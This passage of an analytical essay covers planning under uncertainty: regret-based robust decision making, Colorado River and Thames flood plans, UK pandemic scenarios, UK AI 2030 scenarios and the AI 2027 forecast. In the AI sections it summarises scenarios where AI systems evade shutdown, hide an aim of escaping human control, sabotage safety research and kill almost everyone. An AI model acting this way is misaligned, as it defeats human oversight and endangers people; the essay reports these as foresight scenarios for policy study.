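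The analysts then run each strategy through the model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions about rainfall, demand, prices and so on. Each set of assumptions is one future. The analysts try to cover the whole plausible range, including futures most people think unlikely, so the number of futures of a given kind doesn't indicate how probable that kind is.

To compare strategies, analysts often calculate each one's regret in each future. If V(s, f) is the value of strategy s in future f, then:

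Regret(s, f) = [highest V(any strategy, f)] − V(s, f)

Suppose that a town scores three strategies from 0 to 100 in three futures. In this invented example, the regrets are in brackets.

| Strategy | Wet future | Average future | Dry future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 100 (0) | 80 (0) | 10 (65) | 65 |
| Build everything now | 60 (40) | 70 (10) | 75 (0) | 40 |
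| Build in stages | 90 (10) | 75 (5) | 60 (15) | 15 |

Building in stages is not the best strategy in any of the three futures, but its regret never exceeds 15. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is building in stages. But under Savage's rule, a single far-fetched future can determine the choice. RDM analysts more often count the futures in which a strategy's regret, or its cost, stays within an agreed limit. Different rules can rank the same strategies differently, so planners also have to decide which rule to use.

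Planners can reintroduce probabilities at the end of the analysis. If the wet and average futures are equally likely, building in stages has the highest average score whenever the chance of the dry future is between about 13% and 54%. Below that range the current plan scores highest, and above it building everything now does. Councillors who think the chance of drought is 20% and councillors who think it is 50% can therefore vote for the same strategy. RDM's developers call this agreeing on decisions instead of agreeing on assumptions.

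### Scenario discovery

In the town's case, it is easy to see that drought would ruin the current plan. With thousands of futures and a dozen uncertain quantities, the cause of failure is too hard to find by eye, so analysts use scenario discovery. They mark each future as a success or a failure for the plan. An algorithm then looks for a few simple limits, such as "rainfall down by at least 10% and demand up by at least 20%", that enclose many of the failures and few of the successes. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice to raise the share of failures among those that remain.

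Two measures describe how good the limits are:

Coverage = failures inside the limits ÷ all failures

Density = failures inside the limits ÷ all futures inside the limits

Suppose a plan fails in 120 of 200 futures. One set of limits encloses 100 futures, 90 of them failures, so its coverage is 75% and its density is 90%. A looser set encloses 150 futures, 110 of them failures, which raises coverage to 92% but lowers density to 73%. The looser set misses fewer failures but gives more false alarms. Adding more conditions can improve the fit, but it makes the scenario harder to remember and use.

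Pierre Wack did something similar by hand at Shell when he listed the three miracles that the official oil forecast depended on. Scenario discovery makes the search repeatable and reduces the temptation to pick whichever future makes the best story. People still choose the model, the range of each uncertainty and what counts as success or failure.

In the last step, planners revise the strategy to cope with the conditions they found and test it against the futures again. They may add an action that limits the damage or makes the dangerous conditions less likely. They repeat the cycle until they can accept the remaining failures.

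### The Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats sewage in a part of Southern California where suburbs were replacing farms. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and left out climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how RAND helped the agency test this plan from 2007.

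RAND ran the plan through 200 futures to 2030, which differed in climate, the price of imported water, people's use of water-saving technology, and how far the agency met its own targets. The agency counted the plan as failing in a future if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

Most of these failures occurred when three of the six uncertain quantities changed together: rain and snowfall declined by at least 10%, the share that soaked into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than the agency expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan generally did reasonably well.

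RAND then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, in which managers checked every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set threshold, and acted if it had. Adding these checks to the first steps of the 2005 plan cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25. A fixed plan that made every proposed improvement immediately would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been the hardest to carry out. RAND ranked the plans by difficulty because it had no good cost figures for the improvements.

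Most of the gain came from the five-yearly checks, which also depend most on how people behave. In the simulation, managers always noticed the growing gap and closed it. A real agency would then have to find the money and persuade its customers to pay. A future that misses the cost limit by 1% also counts the same as one that misses it by 50%, so the extra recycling and storage may have had benefits beyond the five futures they rescued.

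Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win support for the plan, even from people who doubted climate change. This is plausible, since sceptics only had to accept that the agency would respond if rainfall declined. But the account comes from the method's developers, who measure success by the model's count of failures. They wrote it as California was entering a severe drought, too early to report how the plan performed.

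### The Colorado River study of 2012

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people. A 1922 agreement divided 15 million acre-feet a year equally between four states upstream and three downstream, and a 1944 treaty allotted another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's big dams, began a study of whether the river could meet these demands until 2060.

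The researchers combined nearly 2,000 possible sequences of Colorado River flow with six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules, producing 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that the downstream states were in danger if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.

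The study's participants then put together four sets of responses, including desalination, reusing wastewater and paying farmers to use less water. A simulated manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the last five years of flow, and started the next project on the list whenever they fell below chosen thresholds. In the futures where supplies declined, the most effective sets cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. One was effective partly because it included everything that any group had proposed, even projects that some groups found unacceptable.

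Evan Bloom, then a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school, extended this work by modelling how planners learn. In one example, a planner begins in 2012 with a 50% chance of declining supplies, a 25% chance of severely declining supplies and a 25% chance of something milder. Supplies then decline severely. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the milder futures but still can't be sure whether the decline is severe. Bloom also found that if the severe case had about a 30% chance, probably none of the study's options would be enough, and the basin would need larger changes, such as water markets.

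Events tested this study soon after it was published, which is unusual for such studies. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix E. DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), the river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record. The drought the study had identified as dangerous was therefore already beginning when the study came out, and Lake Mead has since fallen to a record low. The planners had correctly described the conditions under which their system would fail, but the states did not cut their water use enough to prevent that failure.

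The states developed some of the cheaper and less controversial options, and signed further agreements to save water in 2014 and 2019. Reservoir levels might have fallen faster without these measures, though nobody has shown how much of the water savings was due to the study.

### New rules for the Colorado

The 2007 rules for sharing shortages, which were due to expire in 2026, already used the forecast level of Lake Mead as a signpost, with triggers at three levels. If the lake was forecast to start a year below 1,075 feet, Arizona and Nevada had to take less water, with deeper cuts at 1,050 and 1,025 feet. The first cuts came in 2022, as planned. But even the deepest cut in the rules, 500,000 acre-feet a year, was too small, and later agreements had to add more.

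For the new rules, the Bureau of Reclamation made RDM's approach its main method of analysis. Its staff tested each proposed set of rules in 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. With outside experts, they set goals for 17 subjects, including water deliveries, electricity, fish and air quality, and carried out more than 100 analyses. They also built a website where anyone could design and test rules. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 strategies, and some of this work shaped two of the official proposals.

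The staff ranked the proposals by the percentage of futures in which each met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell, the main reservoir upstream, above 3,500 feet in every month. Such rankings can depend on the mix of futures. Suppose proposal A succeeds in every wet future and 20% of dry ones, while proposal B succeeds in 60% of wet futures and 50% of dry ones. If half the futures are dry, A wins by 60% to 55%. If three quarters are dry, B wins by 52.5% to 40%. The share of dry futures the analysts include has the same effect as a probability, even though they have not called any future likely.

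Scenario discovery avoids most of this problem. For the "Supply Driven" proposal, the analysts found that Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during any ten-year drought. The driest decade on record averaged 11.8 million. A governor can understand this threshold without studying any of the 1,200 futures, but still has to judge whether such a decade will come again.

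In a coalition's comment on the draft, the conservation group Audubon (2026) called the analysis "an important step forward" and said it showed that temporary crisis measures could not work as a long-term strategy. The federal government nevertheless adopted two-year rules five months later.

It did so because the seven states could not agree. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) records that the interior secretary had brought all seven governors together several times without success. By August, after the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, the two main reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet, about a quarter of their capacity. The department therefore set broad limits for the ten years to 2036 and plans to issue detailed rules within them, normally every two years. According to Western Water's *The Decision* (2026),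 the first set requires the downstream states to use 1.25 million acre-feet less in both 2027 and 2028. Arizona must give up 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000.

Rewriting the rules every two years lets the government respond to the weather, but under an adaptive plan, people also know in advance what will happen at each reservoir level. The ten-year framework leaves the size of most future cuts, and who will bear them, to later talks. CalMatters' *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026) reports that the uncertainty is complicating water decisions in California, and that no state, agency or federal official has shown the power or the will to end the deadlock.

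Negotiators have since made some progress. In September the United States and Mexico signed an agreement on Mexico's part of the river (Winslow, 2026, *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal*). Arizona, California and Nevada have also drafted a deal and sent it to the federal government, but California's big farm and city water agencies still disagreed about the cuts in early December (Hager, 2026, *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains*). A deal among these three states would also not settle their dispute with the other four.

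The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. In those futures a strategy can have zero regret and still be disastrous, because regret only compares it with the other strategies in the model.

### How adaptive pathways work

Robust decision making shows planners the conditions under which a strategy fails, and adaptive pathways help them decide when to switch to another. Marjolijn Haasnoot of the Dutch research institute Deltares and colleagues set out the fullest version of the adaptive pathways method in 2013.

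Planners first work out each action's tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer meets its goal. A flood barrier, for example, might protect a city until the sea has risen by another 50 centimetres. Engineers can estimate that figure without knowing how fast the sea will rise. The barrier would reach its tipping point in 100 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, and in 50 years if it rises by 10. People who disagree about the climate can therefore agree on the tipping point, even if they disagree about when it will be reached.

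They then draw a pathways map, which looks like a subway map. Its horizontal axis shows the rise in sea level, often with dates underneath for a slow and a fast rise. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with connections to the actions that planners could switch to before then. A pathway is any route across the map. The map also shows which choices would rule out others. For example, if a city builds houses on the only suitable site for a new barrier, it loses every route that includes the barrier.

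Planners set the trigger early enough to cover the lead time:

Trigger = tipping point − (rate of change × lead time)

If replacing the barrier takes 30 years and the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, planners should start once the sea has risen by 35 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, they should start at 20 centimetres. If they set the trigger at 35 centimetres and the sea rises at the faster rate, they will have 15 years for a 30-year project. So they need to monitor the rate of rise as well as the level, and revise the trigger when the rate changes.

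### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood planners had reason to consider how long new defences take to build. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed about 300 people in England, it took almost 30 years to choose, design and build the Thames Barrier, which began protecting the city in 1982. Its designers expected it to provide the intended level of protection until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began to plan what should come next.

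The planners first allowed for water levels up to 4.2 metres higher by 2100, but further research reduced this worst case to 2.7 metres. Their plan, which the government approved in 2012, starts with maintaining and raising the existing walls and keeps several later options open, including an improved barrier or a new one further downstream. Meanwhile, councils have to reserve the land these options might need.

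The planners also found that the existing barrier could serve until about 2070 with some changes. Deferring such a large project saves a lot of money, because at the discount rates the British government uses for public investments, a pound spent 40 years later counts as only about a quarter of a pound today. The engineers who re-examined the barrier deserve much of the credit for the deferral, but waiting would have been riskier without the monitoring and the reserved land.

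The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, such as sea level, peak river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. It tries to keep closures to about 50 a year, because frequent use leaves less time for maintenance and makes a breakdown more likely. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, but 41 of those closures were to make room for river floodwater after exceptional rain, so the total was little evidence about sea level. A planner who treated it as a trigger would have been reacting to one season's weather.

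The plan has a short review every five years and a full one every ten. After the first full review, the Environment Agency published an updated plan in 2023 that brought forward the date for raising the walls through central and west London from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls there allow the barrier to stay open during more high tides. The update also calls for a decision by 2040 on what should replace or improve the barrier, so that the replacement or upgrade can be working by 2070. The original plan had left that decision until about 2050.

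The review worked as intended: the planners looked at the evidence and moved a deadline by 15 years while there was still time to meet it. But so far they have changed only the dates in the plan. Many of the walls belong to private riverside owners, and someone still has to pay to raise them.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Dutch put more of their adaptive plan into law. Since 2012 the Delta Act has provided for a commissioner who reports to parliament every year and a fund for flood protection and fresh water that has averaged roughly €1 billion a year. In 2014 the commissioner proposed long-term strategies, each with measures to take soon and options for later. For example, the planners decided to keep the winter level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, unchanged until 2050, but to leave open the option of letting it rise a little with the sea after that.

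The government reviews these strategies every six years. In the first review, in 2020, the commissioner kept the main strategies and adjusted some of them. One change, made after the severe drought of 2018, was a goal of making the country resilient to water shortages by 2050. The second review was due in 2026.

The most important signal so far came from research on Antarctica. In 2016 climate scientists published a study suggesting that the Antarctic ice sheet could break up much faster than most of their colleagues had assumed. Deltares worked out what this might mean for Dutch flood defences, and in 2019 the government started a research programme on how much sea level rise the current strategies could handle and what might follow them. If it had waited for evidence from tide gauges, it would have lost several years of preparation. Winds and tides move the water level by far more than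 the sea rises in a year, so researchers could show that sea level rise was accelerating on the Dutch coast only in the early 2020s.

That response was sensible but inexpensive. No Dutch strategy has yet reached a tipping point that forced the government to switch to a costly alternative, so it is too early to say whether ministers would act on a trigger when the response is expensive. The Netherlands also has a long history of paying for dikes, and would probably have prepared well with a more conventional method.

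### Better analysis and better decisions

The Thames plan is the best evidence that either method improved a decision. Planners avoided committing to a new barrier too early and changed their dates when the evidence changed. On the Colorado, the analysis improved much more than the decisions did. The Inland Empire changed its plan, but the method's developers did not include the results in their account.

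Lempert and colleagues describe a case outside water planning in which RDM reached the opposite conclusion from a conventional analysis. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities across thousands of simulations and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money if Congress paid almost any share of those owners' losses. This exposed an assumption that few people would have defended. Congress renewed the guarantee, but the analysis may not have decided the matter, since Congress had already extended it once, in 2005, and the property industry wanted it.

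Evaluations of this kind are scarce, and RDM's developers say much more work is needed. The fisheries experiment by Gong and colleagues is one of the few tests with a comparison group, but it measured what people recommended, not the effects on fish stocks.

Another obstacle is the time and money needed to build a model. A laptop can often run a model thousands of times, but building one that people trust can take years. The Bureau of Reclamation had its river model long before it began to write the new rules, and it still held six training webinars and three to six meetings on each of the 17 subjects. RDM's developers admit that many organisations lack the resources to build a model, and they are working on quicker, cheaper versions of the method that use experts' estimates. These versions bring back the reliance on judgement that the simulations were supposed to reduce.

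A model also can't reveal a danger if it leaves out the mechanism that causes it. Running Herman Kahn's nuclear war estimates through 10,000 variations would not have revealed the cooling effect of smoke. River modellers can check their work against a century of measured flows, but no comparable record exists for transformative AI. Its modelling results are therefore less trustworthy than those for a river, though defenders can reply, as with Kahn's table, that written assumptions are easier to criticize than unspoken ones.

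In response to the wider criticism, Lempert says people should judge these methods by the choices they support. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), he argues that planners can manage uncertainty through their choices, without waiting for scientists to remove it. By that standard, the Colorado is a disappointment. But without the analysis, the states would have negotiated with worse information, and they might have argued at length about which forecast of the river to believe.

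They still had to decide who should give up water, and simulations can't answer that question. A plan with low regret for the whole basin can have high regret for Arizona, which takes 61% of the new cuts. Analysts could calculate regret for each state and show which plans spread it more evenly, but a state with strong legal rights to its water would have little reason to accept such a plan.

Timing probably matters as well. The states agreed on the 2007 triggers when the two big reservoirs were about half full and nobody knew when the cuts would come. In 2026 they were negotiating over cuts that would begin within months, and each state could calculate what it would lose.

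## UK government scenarios for pandemic influenza and for AI

Before 2020, British officials used two scenarios to plan for outbreaks of new diseases, whereas the Bureau of Reclamation tested its river rules in 1,200 futures. Only one of the two scenarios described a pandemic. The British government has since published two sets of AI scenarios, with five in each.

### The reasonable worst case

Britain's national risk assessment is a classified list of emergencies that could hit the country. For each one, officials wrote a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of the event, and planners prepared for that. They expected that if the country could cope with the worst case, it could cope with anything milder.

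In the 2019 edition's influenza scenario, a pandemic harmed 32.8 million people, half the population, and killed another 820,000. In the other scenario, a new infectious disease other than influenza harmed 2,000 people and killed 200. The health department had modelled this second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which health authorities contained. The department's expert committee had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak like SARS. Planners assumed that influenza could represent every other disease that might reach pandemic scale.

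*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), from the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The influenza scenario's 820,000 deaths far exceeded the more than 200,000 that Covid-19 caused in the UK, but the two diseases spread differently. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate contacts. The original Covid-19 virus took about five or six days, so mass testing and contact tracing, which a plan for influenza could leave out, had a better chance of slowing it.

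### What the plan left out

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die without effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths. The strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, because planners thought that stopping a new virus was almost certainly impossible.

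Matt Hancock, who had been health secretary for 18 months before the pandemic, told the inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. His time in charge gave him an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. But John Edmunds, a professor who models infectious diseases, also traced the failure to the scenario, which described an epidemic that the government did little to slow. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, adding that it was sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

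As a result, Britain had no testing and tracing system that it could expand quickly. The scenario for a new disease assumed contact tracing would work, but only against a small outbreak. Officials also had not assessed the side effects of a lockdown, and the 2020 lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April. Successive risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 mentioned a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

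Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, said the unit lacked the staff to write several pandemic scenarios. It relied instead on building capabilities the government could adapt quickly to any emergency. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it works only if the scenarios show which capabilities are missing. One extra scenario, in which a disease like SARS spread as widely as influenza, would probably have shown the lack of large-scale testing.

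Hallett disagreed with the several witnesses and departments that described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Hindsight makes that judgement easier. Experts throughout the West had called influenza the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. But the criticism is only that the government should have asked what would happen if the next pandemic were not influenza, which it could have done without predicting Covid-19.

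### The inquiry's remedy and the government's response

Hallett recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk and consider how to prevent emergencies as well as endure them. She said assessments should also cover the harm several emergencies could do together, the effects on vulnerable people, and the country's capacity to respond. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), she also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, outside experts to challenge groupthink, and an independent statutory body for preparedness.

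In its formal response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single worst case. It pointed to guidance that requires departments to write several varied scenarios, and promised to give the variations more prominence. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, a method of assessing each risk by how well prepared the country is for it instead of how likely it is.

But the government kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for general emergency capabilities. That benchmark makes sense for hospital beds or emergency communications, which are useful in many disasters. It is a poor guide to specialised tools such as diagnostic tests, because the need for them depends on the type of emergency as well as its size.

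### Building the AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The team consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It grouped 27 uncertain factors into five "critical uncertainties" (factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict): how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

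For each of the five uncertainties, the team described two extreme outcomes in 2030, giving 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations. The team then compared each outcome with every other to find pairs that did not make sense together. Ruling out one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the pair settles two uncertainties and leaves three open. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting. The team then gave each scenario scores from 1 to 5 and wrote the stories.

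The method makes authors consider combinations they might otherwise miss, such as AI that works exactly as intended and still causes mass unemployment. It also makes their choices easier to inspect than those behind a single story. But voting for interesting futures doesn't select for likely ones, and it can leave gaps. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation, so a department could not use them to test its plans for a future in which countries work closely together.

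The team also left out any largely favourable future, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require new policies. When 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios in workshops, they found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios' design probably influenced the participants, although they had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios.

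### From Slow Burn to Take-Off

For the June 2026 edition, the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and rewrote all the stories. The scores run from the lowest to the highest outcome the team considered plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
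|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and a fall in AI share prices temporarily holds back growth. AI writes nearly all software, but legal worries and public opposition limit its use elsewhere. In "Open Frontier", progress slows because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones, which lowers prices but also helps criminals and hostile states. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, some of which gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

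In both the "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" scenarios, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In the first, people still supervise most tasks, companies use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable while wages rise. In the second, companies replace staff with AI, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves Britain. Both scenarios have the same capability score, so a finance ministry that tracked only AI's abilities could not tell which one the country was heading for.

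In "Take-Off", AI begins to automate AI research and then, from 2029, outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China race to build it, and the leading system runs critical infrastructure while hiding its aim of escaping human control. Economic growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels.

Take-Off is the only one of the five scenarios with the highest level of capability, and it also has the lowest level of security. In the 2023 set, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The new set has no scenario about extremely capable AI that stays under control, though it could still put millions of people out of work. The old risk assessments had a similar gap, because influenza was their only disease of pandemic scale.

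### What events overtook

Each story in the 2023 set lists turning points for 2025, which readers can now check. Readers had little time to use these as warnings, because the office did not publish the set until April 2025.

The closest match to real events was in "AI 'Wild West'", in which authoritarian states began to sell cheap, advanced AI around the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to train than its Western rivals, and China has since taken the lead in downloadable models. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers built more efficient systems because a conflict had interrupted chip supplies, but in reality such systems arrived without the conflict.

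Other turning points did not happen. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres led developers to build specialised systems, but in reality the leading companies continued to build general-purpose ones. In "AI Disappoints", an investment bust caused a brief financial crisis in 2025, but the largest technology companies actually more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. That story's 2030 AI still struggled with complex reasoning and high-quality video, which real systems could handle by 2025. Because the five stories contradict one another, some of their turning points were bound to be closer to real events than others, so the DeepSeek match is only modest evidence of foresight.

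The 2026 edition reflects much higher expectations of AI. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, in which AI is much more useful. "AI 'Wild West'" became Open Frontier, and the Government Office for Science cut its capability score from 3 to 1 because it now represented a slowdown. Augmented Growth was new and gave departments a hopeful scenario, which the first set had lacked.

The new scenarios may become outdated just as quickly. In the middle two, AI in 2030 can complete tasks such as software projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, and METR's figure for February 2026 was 12 hours, a little less than four doublings short. Models would reach month-long tasks in early 2027 at the recent pace of one doubling every three months, or in spring 2028 at the slower pace of seven months, which the office also cites. The office calls these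 two scenarios a continuation of current trends, but on this measure they amount to a marked slowdown. Part of the difference arises because METR requires a model to succeed only half the time, while the scenarios describe systems that rarely make mistakes.

The 2026 stories don't list turning points for the next year or two, and most of their dated events fall in 2028 or 2029. The office instead advises departments to ask what they would need to monitor to know which future is approaching, so each department has to choose its own indicators.

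### Leaving out the probabilities

Like Global Trends, neither British set gives probabilities for its scenarios. The office argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. It also says the future will mix elements of several scenarios, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%. A more practical reason is that readers may ignore a scenario marked 5% if another is marked 50%.

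The pandemic seems to support this argument. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the national risk assessment in 2021 and recommended that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities. Hallett agreed, because governments also need to plan for unlikely events.

However, officials can hardly have left a coronavirus pandemic off the list because it was too improbable. In 2014 and 2016, they excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. Even a once-in-a-thousand-years event has about a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in five years, which is 100 times the threshold, and two dangerous coronaviruses had emerged in the previous 15 years. A rough estimate would have put a coronavirus pandemic well above the threshold, so asking for probabilities might have helped.

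Whether a department needs a probability depends on what it wants to fund. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £100 million and would save £1 billion if AI caused mass unemployment, but nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of mass unemployment is above 10%, so officials whose estimates range from 20% to 50% can all support it. But if the scheme costs £400 million, the chance has to be above 40%, and the same officials will disagree. The scenarios describe the problem the scheme would address, but they cannot help the Treasury decide whether to spend the £400 million.

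Readers will also infer probabilities that nobody has defended. Two of the five futures involve slower progress, two involve continued progress and one involves a take-off, so a hurried reader might assume chances of 40%, 40% and 20%. One of the office's main findings is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. That counts against Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at that level, but the office gives no number that anyone could later check.

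The office could avoid most of these problems by giving probability ranges for its three levels of capability rather than for its five stories. The levels don't overlap, so their chances can add up to 100%, and forecasters could update them every few months. Departments would still need all five stories, because a take-off could do enough damage to justify preparing for it even if its chance were only 5%.

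### Leaving out British policy

The office left new UK policies out of the stories so that departments could test their own. If a story included a new law on AI, officials could not easily work out what would have happened without it. The office conceded in the first edition that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

The influenza scenario in the 2019 risk assessment also left out the effect of countermeasures, because it would depend on the virus. That was a sensible starting point for comparing possible responses, but planners treated the projected deaths as inevitable and prepared to manage them. The AI scenarios are less likely to cause this mistake, because the office explains what it has left out and how to add policies. In one exercise, called backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

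A department deciding what to spend still cannot see what the others will do. The education department might pay for large retraining programmes while the Treasury plans to support the same workers through the benefits system. Each would be testing its plan against a scenario in which the other did nothing, and they might pay twice for one problem and neglect another. Policies also have side effects, as the lockdowns did. Switching off a dangerous AI system could disrupt hospitals that had come to depend on it, but a department will discover this only if it includes the shutdown in its scenario.

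The office doesn't strictly follow its own rule. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on international safety standards, and AI has transformed public services. Britain could hardly have joined such an agreement or transformed its health service without government action. A department that uses this scenario as a baseline may treat these benefits as free, though it might have to help pay for them.

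A better design would give each scenario in two versions, one without new policies and one with the measures ministers have already announced. Hallett similarly recommended that risk assessments set out what could happen if the government intervenes. When the government responded to the inquiry, the UK Health Security Agency was already using some scenarios of this kind for health risks.

### How departments have used the scenarios

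Twelve departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for the 2026 edition. The Government Office for Science gives only one detailed example of a department using its scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the new set to test its strategies.

The department's team reinterpreted the uncertainties for the health service. Under "global cooperation", for example, it considered whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it from abroad. The team then extended three of the scenarios further into the future and examined what each would mean for patients, staff, social care and inequality. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used their answers to refine the scenarios.

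This was serious work, more than most readers of Global Trends are known to have done. However, the Government Office for Science does not report that the health department changed a budget, a contract or a policy because of the exercise. It may have influenced unpublished decisions, or it may still influence later ones. For now, the exercise is good evidence that officials used the scenarios, but there is almost no evidence that this improved their decisions.

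The department also dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It treated highly capable AI as a certainty, reasoning that the important question was how Britain would use it. Nobody had given the five scenarios probabilities, so the team in effect decided for itself which ones deserved attention. Its assumption about capability was reasonable given how fast AI was improving.

But those two stories also include problems other than slow progress. In Open Frontier, criminals and hostile states use freely available AI for frequent cyberattacks, and hospitals are an obvious target. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare even where the technology works. A health service counting on AI to save staff time needs to know what it would do if patients refused it.

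## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, forecasts one sequence of events, whereas the British government wrote five contrasting futures. The scenario moves period by period and includes figures for computing power, revenue and test scores that anyone can check later. Its foreword gives the goal as "predictive accuracy".

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that get steadily better at coding through 2025 and 2026 and speed up its research. Early in 2027, China steals its leading model. Over the following months, OpenBrain's AIs take over coding and then research, and become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff see signs that the AIs are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control, and someone quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee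 of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AIs build successors loyal to themselves, run a growing robot economy through 2028 and 2029, arrange a sham deal between the United States and China, and kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and its AIs do what their makers want, but a small group of officials and executives gains enormous power.

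### How the authors wrote it

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, described how AI 2027 was written on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, joined in the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and repeated the process. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

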